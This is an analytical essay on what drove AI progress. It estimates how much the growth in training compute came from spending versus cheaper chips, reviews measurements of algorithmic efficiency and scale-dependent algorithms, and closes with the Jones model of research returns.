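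For example, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose from 100 to 150 bushels per acre, or about 1.5 bushels a year. In another essay, *Are ideas getting harder to find*, Clancy points out that annual growth therefore slowed from 1.5% to 1.0%. Some economists see this as falling research productivity, while others see the same amount of work producing the same amount of improvement.

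Clancy gives two replies. First, economists usually measure research effort by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, which gives the number of researchers the whole budget could hire. But part of the budget goes to equipment, which improves as technology advances. Under fairly standard assumptions, a constant number of researchers with ever better equipment should therefore be able to sustain exponential growth, but in most fields they have not. Second, people have come to expect proportional improvement, such as computers doubling in speed every few years, and keeping that up has taken more and more effort.

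The first reply is hard to apply to Besiroglu's thesis, which counted authors, not spending, but the second applies better. The error rate in the ImageNet contest could not have kept falling by the same number of percentage points for long, because it can't go below zero. It is more natural to measure the share of remaining errors removed each year, and by that measure the winners improved quickly for years but did not steadily speed up.

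The same pattern appears in chipmaking. Clancy reports that the number of transistors on a chip has grown by a steady 35% a year, while the research effort behind it has grown nearly twentyfold since 1971. But cotton and wheat yields grew steadily for long periods with roughly constant research effort, so research productivity does not always fall.

Guzey and Rischel, whom Clancy cites, argue that such comparisons miss the main source of progress, which is the creation of new categories of technology, as when people invented cars instead of breeding faster horses. Research on each technology could then yield less and less while research as a whole stayed productive. Clancy answers that research productivity is also falling on broad measures, such as years of life saved by medicine and company sales. Those measures change for many reasons besides research, so this answer is not decisive.

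A surge in funding or researcher numbers may only keep the rate of progress from falling, so the flat trend in Besiroglu's data is compatible with a large effect, but it can't be used to measure how large.

### Reports of acceleration

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers tended to say that their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. This need not contradict Besiroglu, whose data end by 2020. Many researchers had joined the field recently, and someone who entered in 2017 would have compared roughly 2017–2020 with 2020–2023. The answers may also reflect how impressive the results looked rather than how fast they were improving. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made existing progress visible to everyone.

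The evidence is firmer for later years. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress accelerated on three of four capability measures, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. It did not find equally strong evidence on the fourth, so the size of the acceleration depends on the measure. Indices that combine many tests suit this question better than single benchmarks, because harder tests can take over when easier ones saturate.

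The timing of the acceleration does not fit a simple link with the number of researchers. NeurIPS attendance grew by 34% a year between 2012 and 2019, a period in which Besiroglu found no visible acceleration in benchmark results. From 2019 to 2025 attendance grew by only about 12% a year, and the acceleration came near the end of that period. If extra people did speed up progress, they more likely did so at the frontier laboratories, where staff numbers were growing much faster. But spending on compute was also rising quickly there, and reasoning models introduced a new way to use compute.

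## How much of the growth in training compute came from spending, and how much from cheaper chips?

Training compute grew about two-billionfold between AlexNet in 2012 and the largest known training run of 2026. Most of that growth came from buying more chips and running them longer. If we count growth in doublings, cheaper computing accounts for a fifth to a quarter of it.

### The trend before and after 2010

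Before deep learning took off, training compute grew about as fast as chips improved. In a 2022 study of milestone models, Epoch AI found that training compute doubled about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010, growing about 1.5-fold a year, although this estimate rests on only 19 models. That is close to Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so budgets for training runs were probably fairly stable. From 2010 to 2022, compute doubled about every six months, growing roughly fourfold a year.

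Newer estimates are similar. Epoch AI put growth in training compute since 2010 at 4.4-fold a year, and the accompanying regression on 428 notable models gave 4.7-fold. Our World in Data gave 4.3-fold in December 2026. For the largest language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports fivefold growth a year since 2020.

The faster trend seems to have started before the surge in spending. Epoch AI's 2022 study found no sudden jump, and its results barely change if the deep learning era starts in 2010 instead of 2012. The 2010 image-recognition networks on Epoch AI's list each used at most 1.5 × 10^15 operations. AlexNet used 4.7 × 10^17, about 300 times as many, on two graphics cards that cost about $1,000 together, so bigger budgets can't explain much of the increase. Cheap graphics chips and a willingness to train for days probably contributed more.

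In late 2015, large companies began training models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time, starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Epoch AI attributes this gap to the companies' larger budgets. Compute for these very large models then doubled only every ten months, so the larger budgets seem to have produced a single jump without faster growth afterwards. But the group contains just 16 models, and the researchers chose them partly by intuition.

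A few unusual models can distort such trends. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated in 2018 that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Alex Lyzhov then argued that growth had stalled, on the grounds that the language model GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute in 2020 as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Epoch AI later left two AlphaGo models out of its trend for the largest models because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Its current estimate for AlphaGo Zero is so much lower that GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute.

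The latest figures are hard to interpret. The highest estimate is 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is less than twice the estimate for xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, but with fivefold annual growth it would have been more than six times as high. Growth may have slowed, or the list may lack the largest runs. According to Our World in Data, about half of all notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives the available figures a margin of error of between threefold and 31-fold in either direction.

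### Spending, prices and training time

Leaving out algorithmic efficiency and allowing for idle chips, the earlier formula for effective compute gives

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in training time and hardware use.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated costs for models that were among the ten largest at their release. The purchase price of the hardware used to train them grew 2.5-fold a year between 2016 and 2023, while price-performance grew about 1.38-fold a year and training time about 1.2-fold. Together, these imply that training compute grew about 4.1-fold a year (2.5 × 1.38 × 1.2). Keeping the chips busier may have added another factor of 1.1 a year, raising the total to about 4.6. Both results fit the measured growth of 4 to 5 times a year.

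Buying the hardware for a training run costs much more than the run itself, because the owner can use the chips again. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million but its final run cost only $40 million. To calculate the cost of a run, they added the price of electricity to the value the chips lost during the run, assuming that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year as better ones appear. The run's cost measures what a company used up, while the purchase price is closer to what it had to raise. Measured by the cost of runs, spending grew 2.4-fold a year. This measure already includes training time, since longer runs cost more, so the formula should not count it again.

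| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price of training hardware | 2.5× | 2016–2023 | Cottier and colleagues |
| Cost of final training run | 2.4× | 2016–2023 | Cottier and colleagues |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | since 2018 | Epoch AI |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | since 2018 | Epoch AI |
| Training time | 1.53× | since 2018 | Epoch AI |
| Hardware use | about 1.1× | since 2018 | Epoch AI |
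| Price-performance, 32-bit arithmetic | 1.38× | up to 2023 | Cottier and colleagues |
| Price-performance, AI chips sold | 1.49× | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |

According to Epoch AI's 2026 figures, training compute grows fivefold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold. Growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar multiply, so their shares are easiest to compare in doublings. Compute doubles 2.3 times a year and spending 1.8 times, so spending accounts for 78% of the growth. The remaining factor of about 1.4 is close to the growth in price-performance.

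The split is similar for chip sales across the whole industry. In Epoch AI's sales data, total spending on AI chips rose 16-fold after inflation, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Spending therefore accounts for 4 of the 5.3 doublings in computing power sold, or 75%. Companies also use these chips to serve customers and run experiments, so the figures cover more than training.

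The table's rates for chip numbers and chip speed give a different split. Epoch AI calculates that about 40% of the growth since 2018 came from using more chips. Its yearly rates imply that longer training contributed about a third and faster chips the rest. But part of the gain in chip speed came from spending more per chip. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016.

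Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects leading models to reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, companies would need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

For four large models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of experiments and research staff. Staff, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total, and energy only 2% to 6%. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the cost of computing hardware for developing a model rose from $4 million to $90 million, so spending on people and chips grew together.

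More spending on compute does not always lead to larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Kaplan, and that figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, used an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). Most of the 2026 models therefore used at most about three times as much training compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the company's compute budget grew about fourfold a year. The largest Claude models may have used more. Much of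 the additional money probably went to experiments and to running models for customers.

### From AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra came out 14 years after AlexNet and used 2 billion times as much training compute (9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 4.7 × 10^17). That is 31 doublings, or 4.6-fold growth a year, in line with the general trend.

To remove the effect of cheaper computing, we need the growth in price-performance over the same 14 years, which would be about 90-fold at 1.38-fold a year or about 270-fold at 1.49-fold a year. The length of Astra's training run is not public, but even a nine-month run would have been only about 50 times as long as AlexNet's, which took five to six days.

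| Factor | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 billion | 31 |
| Price-performance | 90 to 270 | 6.5 to 8 |
| Training time | at most about 50 | at most 5.6 |
| Left for spending on hardware | at least 150,000 to 440,000 | at least 17 to 19 |

Spending on hardware must therefore explain well over half of the doublings. Longer training runs also cost money, because they occupy chips that could do other work. If we count longer runs as spending, spending's share rises to about three-quarters. An error in the estimate for Astra would have little effect on these shares, since even a 31-fold error amounts to only five of the 31 doublings.

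The calculation leaves out the gains from keeping chips busier and using lower-precision arithmetic, which would reduce the growth attributed to spending by a few doublings. But it probably understates how much hardware costs rose. Multiplying AlexNet's $1,000 by 150,000 to 440,000 gives $150 million to $440 million, less than the $800 million for GPT-4's hardware, even though GPT-4 used only about a forty-fifth of Astra's compute. The $1,000 covers only AlexNet's consumer graphics cards and not the computer around them, while large training clusters also need servers and networking. Cottier and colleagues found that AI chips made up only 44% of the cost of a typical final run.

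GPT-4 allows a more direct comparison because we have an estimate of its hardware cost. It used 45 million times as much compute as AlexNet, on hardware that cost 800,000 times as much. Higher spending on hardware therefore accounts for 77% of the doublings in compute, and the share would be larger if we also counted GPT-4's longer training run as spending.

If budgets and training times had stayed at AlexNet's level, a training run in 2026 would have used $1,000 worth of chips for less than a week and could have performed between 4 × 10^19 and 1.3 × 10^20 operations. Inception v3, an image-recognition model, used 10^20 in December 2015. Larger budgets and longer runs had therefore increased training compute about as much in three years as cheaper chips alone would have in fourteen. This comparison leaves out better algorithms, which would have achieved more with the same number of operations.

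### How AI demand changed chips

The split so far treats price-performance as separate from funding, but AI companies' purchases helped to pay for chips designed for neural networks.

Lower-precision arithmetic, which uses fewer bits for each number, is the clearest example of demand from deep learning influencing chip design. Neural networks tolerate the extra rounding, whereas many scientific simulations don't, so without that demand chipmakers would have had less reason to build so many low-precision circuits.

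The usual measures of price-performance largely miss this gain. The rate of 1.38-fold a year covers only 32-bit arithmetic, and Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) warns that real performance in training may be higher than its own 32-bit series shows. The rate of 1.49-fold comes from multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the number of bits shows no improvement. But Epoch AI's estimates of training compute count an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one. If speed doubles each time the number of bits halves, switching from 32 to 8 bits quadruples training compute, a gain that neither rate includes.

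Specifications can also exaggerate the benefit of new chips. According to Epoch AI's figures, which use peak speeds, Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 offer 1.8 and 2.3 times the performance per dollar of the H100, which belongs to the earlier Hopper generation. The think tank IFP estimates that advanced Hopper chips offer about 70% of Blackwell's performance per dollar for training, which implies a gain of only about 1.4-fold.

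Chips improved substantially without demand from AI. Before 2010, AI companies bought too few chips to influence their design, yet training compute grew 1.5-fold a year. The graphics cards that trained AlexNet were made for video games. Price-performance also did not improve faster as AI spending rose, which suggests that this spending did not greatly accelerate chip progress. The GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 from nine years earlier, an improvement of 49% a year. Epoch AI found the same rate for 2023 to 2025, when spending on AI chips rose 16-fold.

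The steady rate could mean that most of this progress would have happened without AI money, or that AI money kept it from slowing as chips became harder to improve and chipmaking needed ever more research. The rate has also varied widely over short periods. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Three years of data is too little to establish a change in the long-run trend.

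High demand also kept chips expensive. Cottier and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost about $5,300 to manufacture, and Epoch AI uses a price of $30,000 for 2023. The difference pays for research and other costs as well as profit. When buyers compete for a limited supply, part of any new funding raises prices instead of adding chips. Google largely avoids Nvidia's margin by designing its own Tensor Processing Units. In late 2025, its v6e chip offered nearly six times as much performance per dollar as the H100, although the comparison favors Google's chip because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, not a market price.

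Companies that pay Nvidia's high margins may still benefit later. Nvidia can spend some of the profit on its next designs, and high prices encourage Google and Amazon to develop alternatives. The surge in funding could therefore have reduced how much compute a dollar bought at first and increased it a few years later.

We can roughly estimate how much of the hardware gain AI demand paid for by treating the 90-fold rise in 32-bit price-performance since 2012 as general progress. The higher figure of 270-fold, multiplied by four for lower precision, gives a total gain of about 1,100-fold. AI-specific design would then have contributed the remaining factor of 12, or about a third of the doublings in price-performance. This is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because the 270-fold figure rests on a rate of 1.49-fold a year, and the statistical uncertainty around that rate is wide enough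 to include 1.38, the rate behind the 90-fold figure. However, the 32-bit rate itself comes from chips used for machine learning, so AI money may have contributed to that as well.

On these assumptions, general chip progress accounts for 6.5 of the 31 doublings in training compute between AlexNet and GPT-6 Astra, or about a fifth. If chips had instead improved 1.5-fold a year, the rate at which training compute grew before 2010, the share would be about a quarter. Nearly all the rest required more spending on additional chips, longer runs or hardware designed for neural networks.

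## How much did better algorithms contribute, and did they depend on compute?

Better algorithms probably contributed about as much to deep learning's progress as the growth in training compute. Estimates of the gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.7-fold a year for image recognition in the 2010s to as much as 60-fold a year for recent language models, for which one researcher's best guess is about tenfold. But some of the most important algorithms save little compute in small training runs and a lot in large ones, so part of the measured gain appeared only because training runs grew.

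### Holding performance fixed

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to pick a level of performance that an old model reached and see how much compute newer methods need to match it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. They re-implemented 15 popular models and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. It halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

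The result depends heavily on the chosen performance target. If an old method could have reached the target with slightly more compute, newer methods save little. If the target is close to today's best performance, the old method might need a vast amount of compute or never reach it, and almost all of the improvement looks algorithmic. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that Hernandez and Brown's rate could vary by about a factor of ten between an easy and a difficult target.

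Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation to the published results of more than 100 image-recognition models instead of choosing a single target. The equation predicts accuracy from training compute, the number of training images and the year. They count any improvement over time that compute and images can't explain as algorithmic progress. In the fitted equation, one extra year helps about as much as multiplying training compute by 2.8. Their main estimate is slightly lower, with the compute needed for a given accuracy halving every nine months, a 2.5-fold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4 to 25 months, or from an eightfold to a 1.4-fold gain each year.

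### Dividing the credit between algorithms and compute

Knowing the rate does not settle how much of the improvement in accuracy came from algorithms. Suppose an old model scores 60% and a new one 84%, and the new one uses both better algorithms and more compute. Suppose we also know how the two mixed cases would have scored (all the numbers are invented):

| | Old algorithms | New algorithms |
|---|---|---|
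| Old compute | 60% | 70% |
| New compute | 66% | 84% |

How much of the accuracy gain we credit to algorithms depends on whether we add them before or after the compute, and that order is arbitrary. If we add the compute first, accuracy rises by 6 points, and the new algorithms then add 18. If we change the algorithms first, they add 10 points, and the compute then adds 14.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Algorithms get (18 + 10) / 2 = 14 points and compute gets (6 + 14) / 2 = 10, so algorithms receive 58% of the credit. With a third input, such as data, there are six orders to average.

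Erdil and Besiroglu used this method with their fitted equation and concluded that algorithms and compute had been about equally important. The shares vary with the models compared. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 2015 design, algorithms are credited with 65% of the improvement and compute with 35%. From AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a much larger 2020 model trained on many more images, algorithms and compute are credited with 44% each and data with the remaining 12%.

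The Shapley value divides credit fairly, but it does not measure how much of the gain would have been lost without one of the inputs. In the example, compute alone adds 6 points and algorithms alone add 10. The other 8 points appear only when both are present, and the method splits them evenly. Without the new compute, the model would have lost 14 points of its 24-point gain, and without the new algorithms it would have lost 18. These losses add up to more than the whole gain because each input makes the other more useful.

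### A 1989 network with modern methods

Andrej Karpathy tried a more direct test in 2022. He rebuilt a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had described in 1989 and gradually added modern techniques. These included a newer training procedure, a simpler response function for the neurons and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the changes cut the error rate by more than half without extra compute or data. Later ideas would therefore have helped even with the compute and data used in 1989.

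Karpathy also tried a miniature Vision Transformer, one of the designs behind the best recent image models, with the same compute as the 1989 network, but it did not perform well. Some modern methods are better at any size, while others help only with more compute than researchers had in 1989.

Algorithms have also mattered in fields without deep learning's surge in funding. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a comparison of old and new software for linear programming, a standard method for planning problems such as scheduling. Hardware became about 20 times faster, while algorithms became 9 times faster on ordinary problems and about 50 times faster on those requiring whole-number answers. In computer chess, hardware contributed about twice as much as software. Deep learning's roughly even split between hardware and algorithms is therefore not unusual, and does not by itself suggest that the surge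 in funding made algorithms more important.

### Estimates for language models

The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year.

The method wrongly assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. It overestimates the effect of compute if laboratories with large budgets also have the best algorithms, and underestimates it if small models get published mainly when their algorithms are unusually good. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the 2024 paper, cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate of algorithmic progress could be as little as a ninth of that paper's estimate.

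Later estimates are mostly higher. In 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. A model's position on this scale depends on its training compute and the quality of its algorithms:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of different sizes with the same methods, so differences in capability should mostly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that gain with compute alone would have required multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, so algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

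That figure is very sensitive to k. It is fourfold a year with the k from the Llama 2 models and twentyfold with the k from the Llama 3.1 models, and statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1 and 50. Algorithms' share of the progress varies less. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year in total, so a rise of 0.297 in b accounts for 54% of their progress. The share is 47% with the k from Llama 2 and 73% with the k from Llama 3.1. If extra compute adds little capability, more of the progress must have come from algorithms, but their share can't exceed 100% however large the efficiency multiple becomes.

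The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It estimates that the compute needed to match existing models fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the forum version objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Both are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

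With so few models, comparing two of them can produce absurd rates of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of more than 200 million times (5^12) in a year.

| Source | Models | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
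| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, from 2012 | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Language, up to 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Language, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | – |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | Language, recent | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Newer estimates are higher, but this is weak evidence that algorithmic progress sped up, because they use different methods and measures of performance. They also include some of the gains from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which the 2024 paper left out.

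These estimates count some improvements in data as better algorithms. Developers now filter their training text carefully, pay for specialized examples and generate artificial ones. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so a gain that looks purely algorithmic may depend on an earlier, larger training run. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled and still found fast progress, so distillation can't fully explain it.

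### Gains that grow with compute

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the language model DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. That would be surprising, because the two models have fairly similar designs.

The 2024 paper's rate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions could account for it. They took a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

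Most of the newer components saved less than half of the compute, and many saved much less. The team also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading type of language model before 2017. In small training runs, all the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including generous estimates from other research of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces and "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each word, brought the total to only about 76-fold, leaving a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

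The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, each with up to a few tens of millions of adjustable weights. For both types, loss fell with training compute C according to

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α),

where 1.9 is the estimated lowest possible loss and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer gained more from each increase in compute. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Dividing by C gives an efficiency advantage that grows as C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

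The advantage was 7.9-fold at about 10^15 operations and 29-fold at a lower loss that took more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold. By contrast, a Transformer with four of its components reverted to early versions had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, so the later refinements help by roughly the same factor at any size.

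A second change also mattered more in large runs. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan published advice on how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. A developer with 100 times as much compute who followed it would make the model about 29 times larger and use about 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that both should grow at about the same rate, which in this example means roughly tenfold each. The earlier advice works reasonably well at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but wastes more and more compute beyond them.

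Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| More training text relative to model size | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

The first two changes depend on scale and together account for 88% of the doublings. (*Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that an earlier version of the study gave 91% for a larger budget.) A 3,360-fold gain over the eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year, while a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5-fold a year. Better data or many small inventions might explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap between the two totals.

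The 88% figure is the share of algorithmic progress that came from methods that work better at scale. These methods already helped in small training runs, so less than 88% of the gain came from larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20-fold for training runs of 10^16 operations. AlexNet, in 2012, used 47 times as much compute. If the total gain grows as C^0.39, where C is training compute, the same inventions would make a language model trained with as much compute as AlexNet about 90 times as efficient. Going from 90-fold to 3,360-fold required larger training runs. That increase is a factor of 37, or about 5 of the 11.7 doublings, so by this rough calculation a little under half of the gain depended on growth in compute after 2012.

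### How far to trust the extrapolation

The 2023 figure is extrapolated from LSTM runs that used fewer than 10^17 operations, so it depends on the pattern continuing over another five orders of magnitude. Even if the curves stay fixed at a measured point, changing the gap between their exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total gain from 3,360-fold to as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout this range, so the general conclusion is more certain than the exact figures. However, researchers have spent years tuning large Transformers and had little reason to do the same for LSTMs, so a better way to train large LSTMs could weaken that conclusion.

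The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers with no new inventions after the first model, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, therefore argues that the effect only slightly distorts AI companies' own measurements. Companies probably compare each new model with their previous methods, not with an LSTM. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. If the company instead tested its 2026 methods with the 2025 compute budget, the gain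 would be 2.5-fold, which means that growth in compute inflated the first figure by a third.

A bias of one third is small for a single year, but repeated every year it compounds to about 18-fold over a decade. Scale-dependence can therefore matter greatly for the long-run record even if it barely affects the progress a company sees from one model to the next.

### Spending as a source of algorithmic progress

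If many algorithms help only in large training runs, spending on compute produces some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress. Spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute. If a little under half of the algorithmic gain depended on that growth, about a third of the gain up to 2023 came from spending on larger runs (0.45 × 0.75 ≈ 0.34). This estimate is very uncertain, but a simple split between compute and algorithms leaves the effect out.

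The gains from more compute also depended on better algorithms. Without the Transformer, the same money would have trained large LSTMs, which improve more slowly with compute. The Transformer was already useful before budgets grew sharply, with an estimated advantage of about 77-fold in 2017.

Large budgets also help researchers recognize good ideas. Some methods work well only in large runs and others only in small ones, so a laboratory that can't afford large tests may choose the wrong method. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Part of the error in the 2020 advice on model size also came from experimenting with small models.

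Companies with large budgets therefore gained more from published algorithms than universities did. At 10^16 operations, the total gain from better algorithms was about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give over ten years, so someone who trained only small models could reasonably have concluded that chips had improved faster than algorithms.

### Progress at Anthropic without much larger runs

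The most recent evidence fits this account less well. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, used at most about three times as much training compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. At the usual fivefold growth a year, training compute would have risen more than tenfold in a year and a half.

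If the advantage of better algorithms grows as C^0.39, where C is compute, tripling compute would increase that advantage only about 1.5 times. Larger training runs therefore can't explain much of Anthropic's recent progress. Epoch AI notes more generally that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely explanation.

Reinforcement learning is another algorithmic improvement. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite its better pretraining loss.

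*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The trend can't show how much of the faster decline came from algorithms, data or larger training runs.

Kaplan can see the compute behind every Claude model, which outside researchers have to estimate. But "dominated" is imprecise, and the statement covers recent years, when reinforcement learning was new and improving quickly. It does not conflict with a roughly even split over the whole period since 2012.

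It also does not mean that money mattered less. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the statement, explains that this is because experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning all need it. If Anthropic's fast-growing compute budget helped its researchers find better methods, those methods are recorded as algorithmic progress even though funding helped produce them.

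## How much progress does a tenfold rise in research effort buy?

Economists have a standard model of how research effort turns into progress. When researchers fit it to data on chess software, image recognition and reinforcement learning, the central estimates imply that a tenfold rise in effort eventually makes algorithms about 7 to 40 times as efficient as they would otherwise be. The data behind these figures are thin, and the model assumes that extra effort speeds up progress.

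### The Jones model

The model comes from *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995). Jones wrote about whole economies, but others have since applied the same kind of equation to single technologies. With A for algorithmic efficiency and E for research effort, it reads

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β).

This is the growth-rate form of the earlier equation for benchmarks, with θ in place of c and β in place of 1 − φ. As before, λ describes how much extra effort helps at a given moment, and is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly progress gets harder. If β is 0.5 and efficiency has risen fourfold, the same effort produces half the previous growth rate.

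The research group Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), gives two reasons to expect this kind of relationship. Researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so each new gain takes more work. And a typical idea improves software by some percentage rather than a fixed amount, so a constant stream of ideas produces exponential growth.

Suppose that growth has settled at a steady rate. Then E^λ and A^β must rise by the same factor, since otherwise growth would speed up or slow down. When effort doubles, E^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ. For A^β to rise by just as much, A must rise by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is λ/β doublings. This ratio is the returns to research:

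r = λ / β.

When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, r also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In the long run, a tenfold rise in effort multiplies efficiency by 10^r.

In earlier models β was zero, so a permanent increase in the number of researchers made growth permanently faster. Jones proposed his model because research effort in industrialized countries had risen enormously without faster economic growth. With a positive β, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows rather than on how many there are.

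| Exponents | Effect of a one-off tenfold rise in effort |
|---|---|
| λ = 0, β = 0 | None, because efficiency grows at the same rate however many people work on it |
| λ = 1, β = 0 | Growth becomes ten times as fast and stays that way |
| λ and β both positive | Growth speeds up for a while and leaves a permanent lead |

Steady progress alongside fast-growing effort contradicts λ = 1, β = 0. But it is equally consistent with both λ = β = 0, where effort has no effect on progress, and positive values of λ and β whose effects offset each other.

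### Moore's law and the US economy

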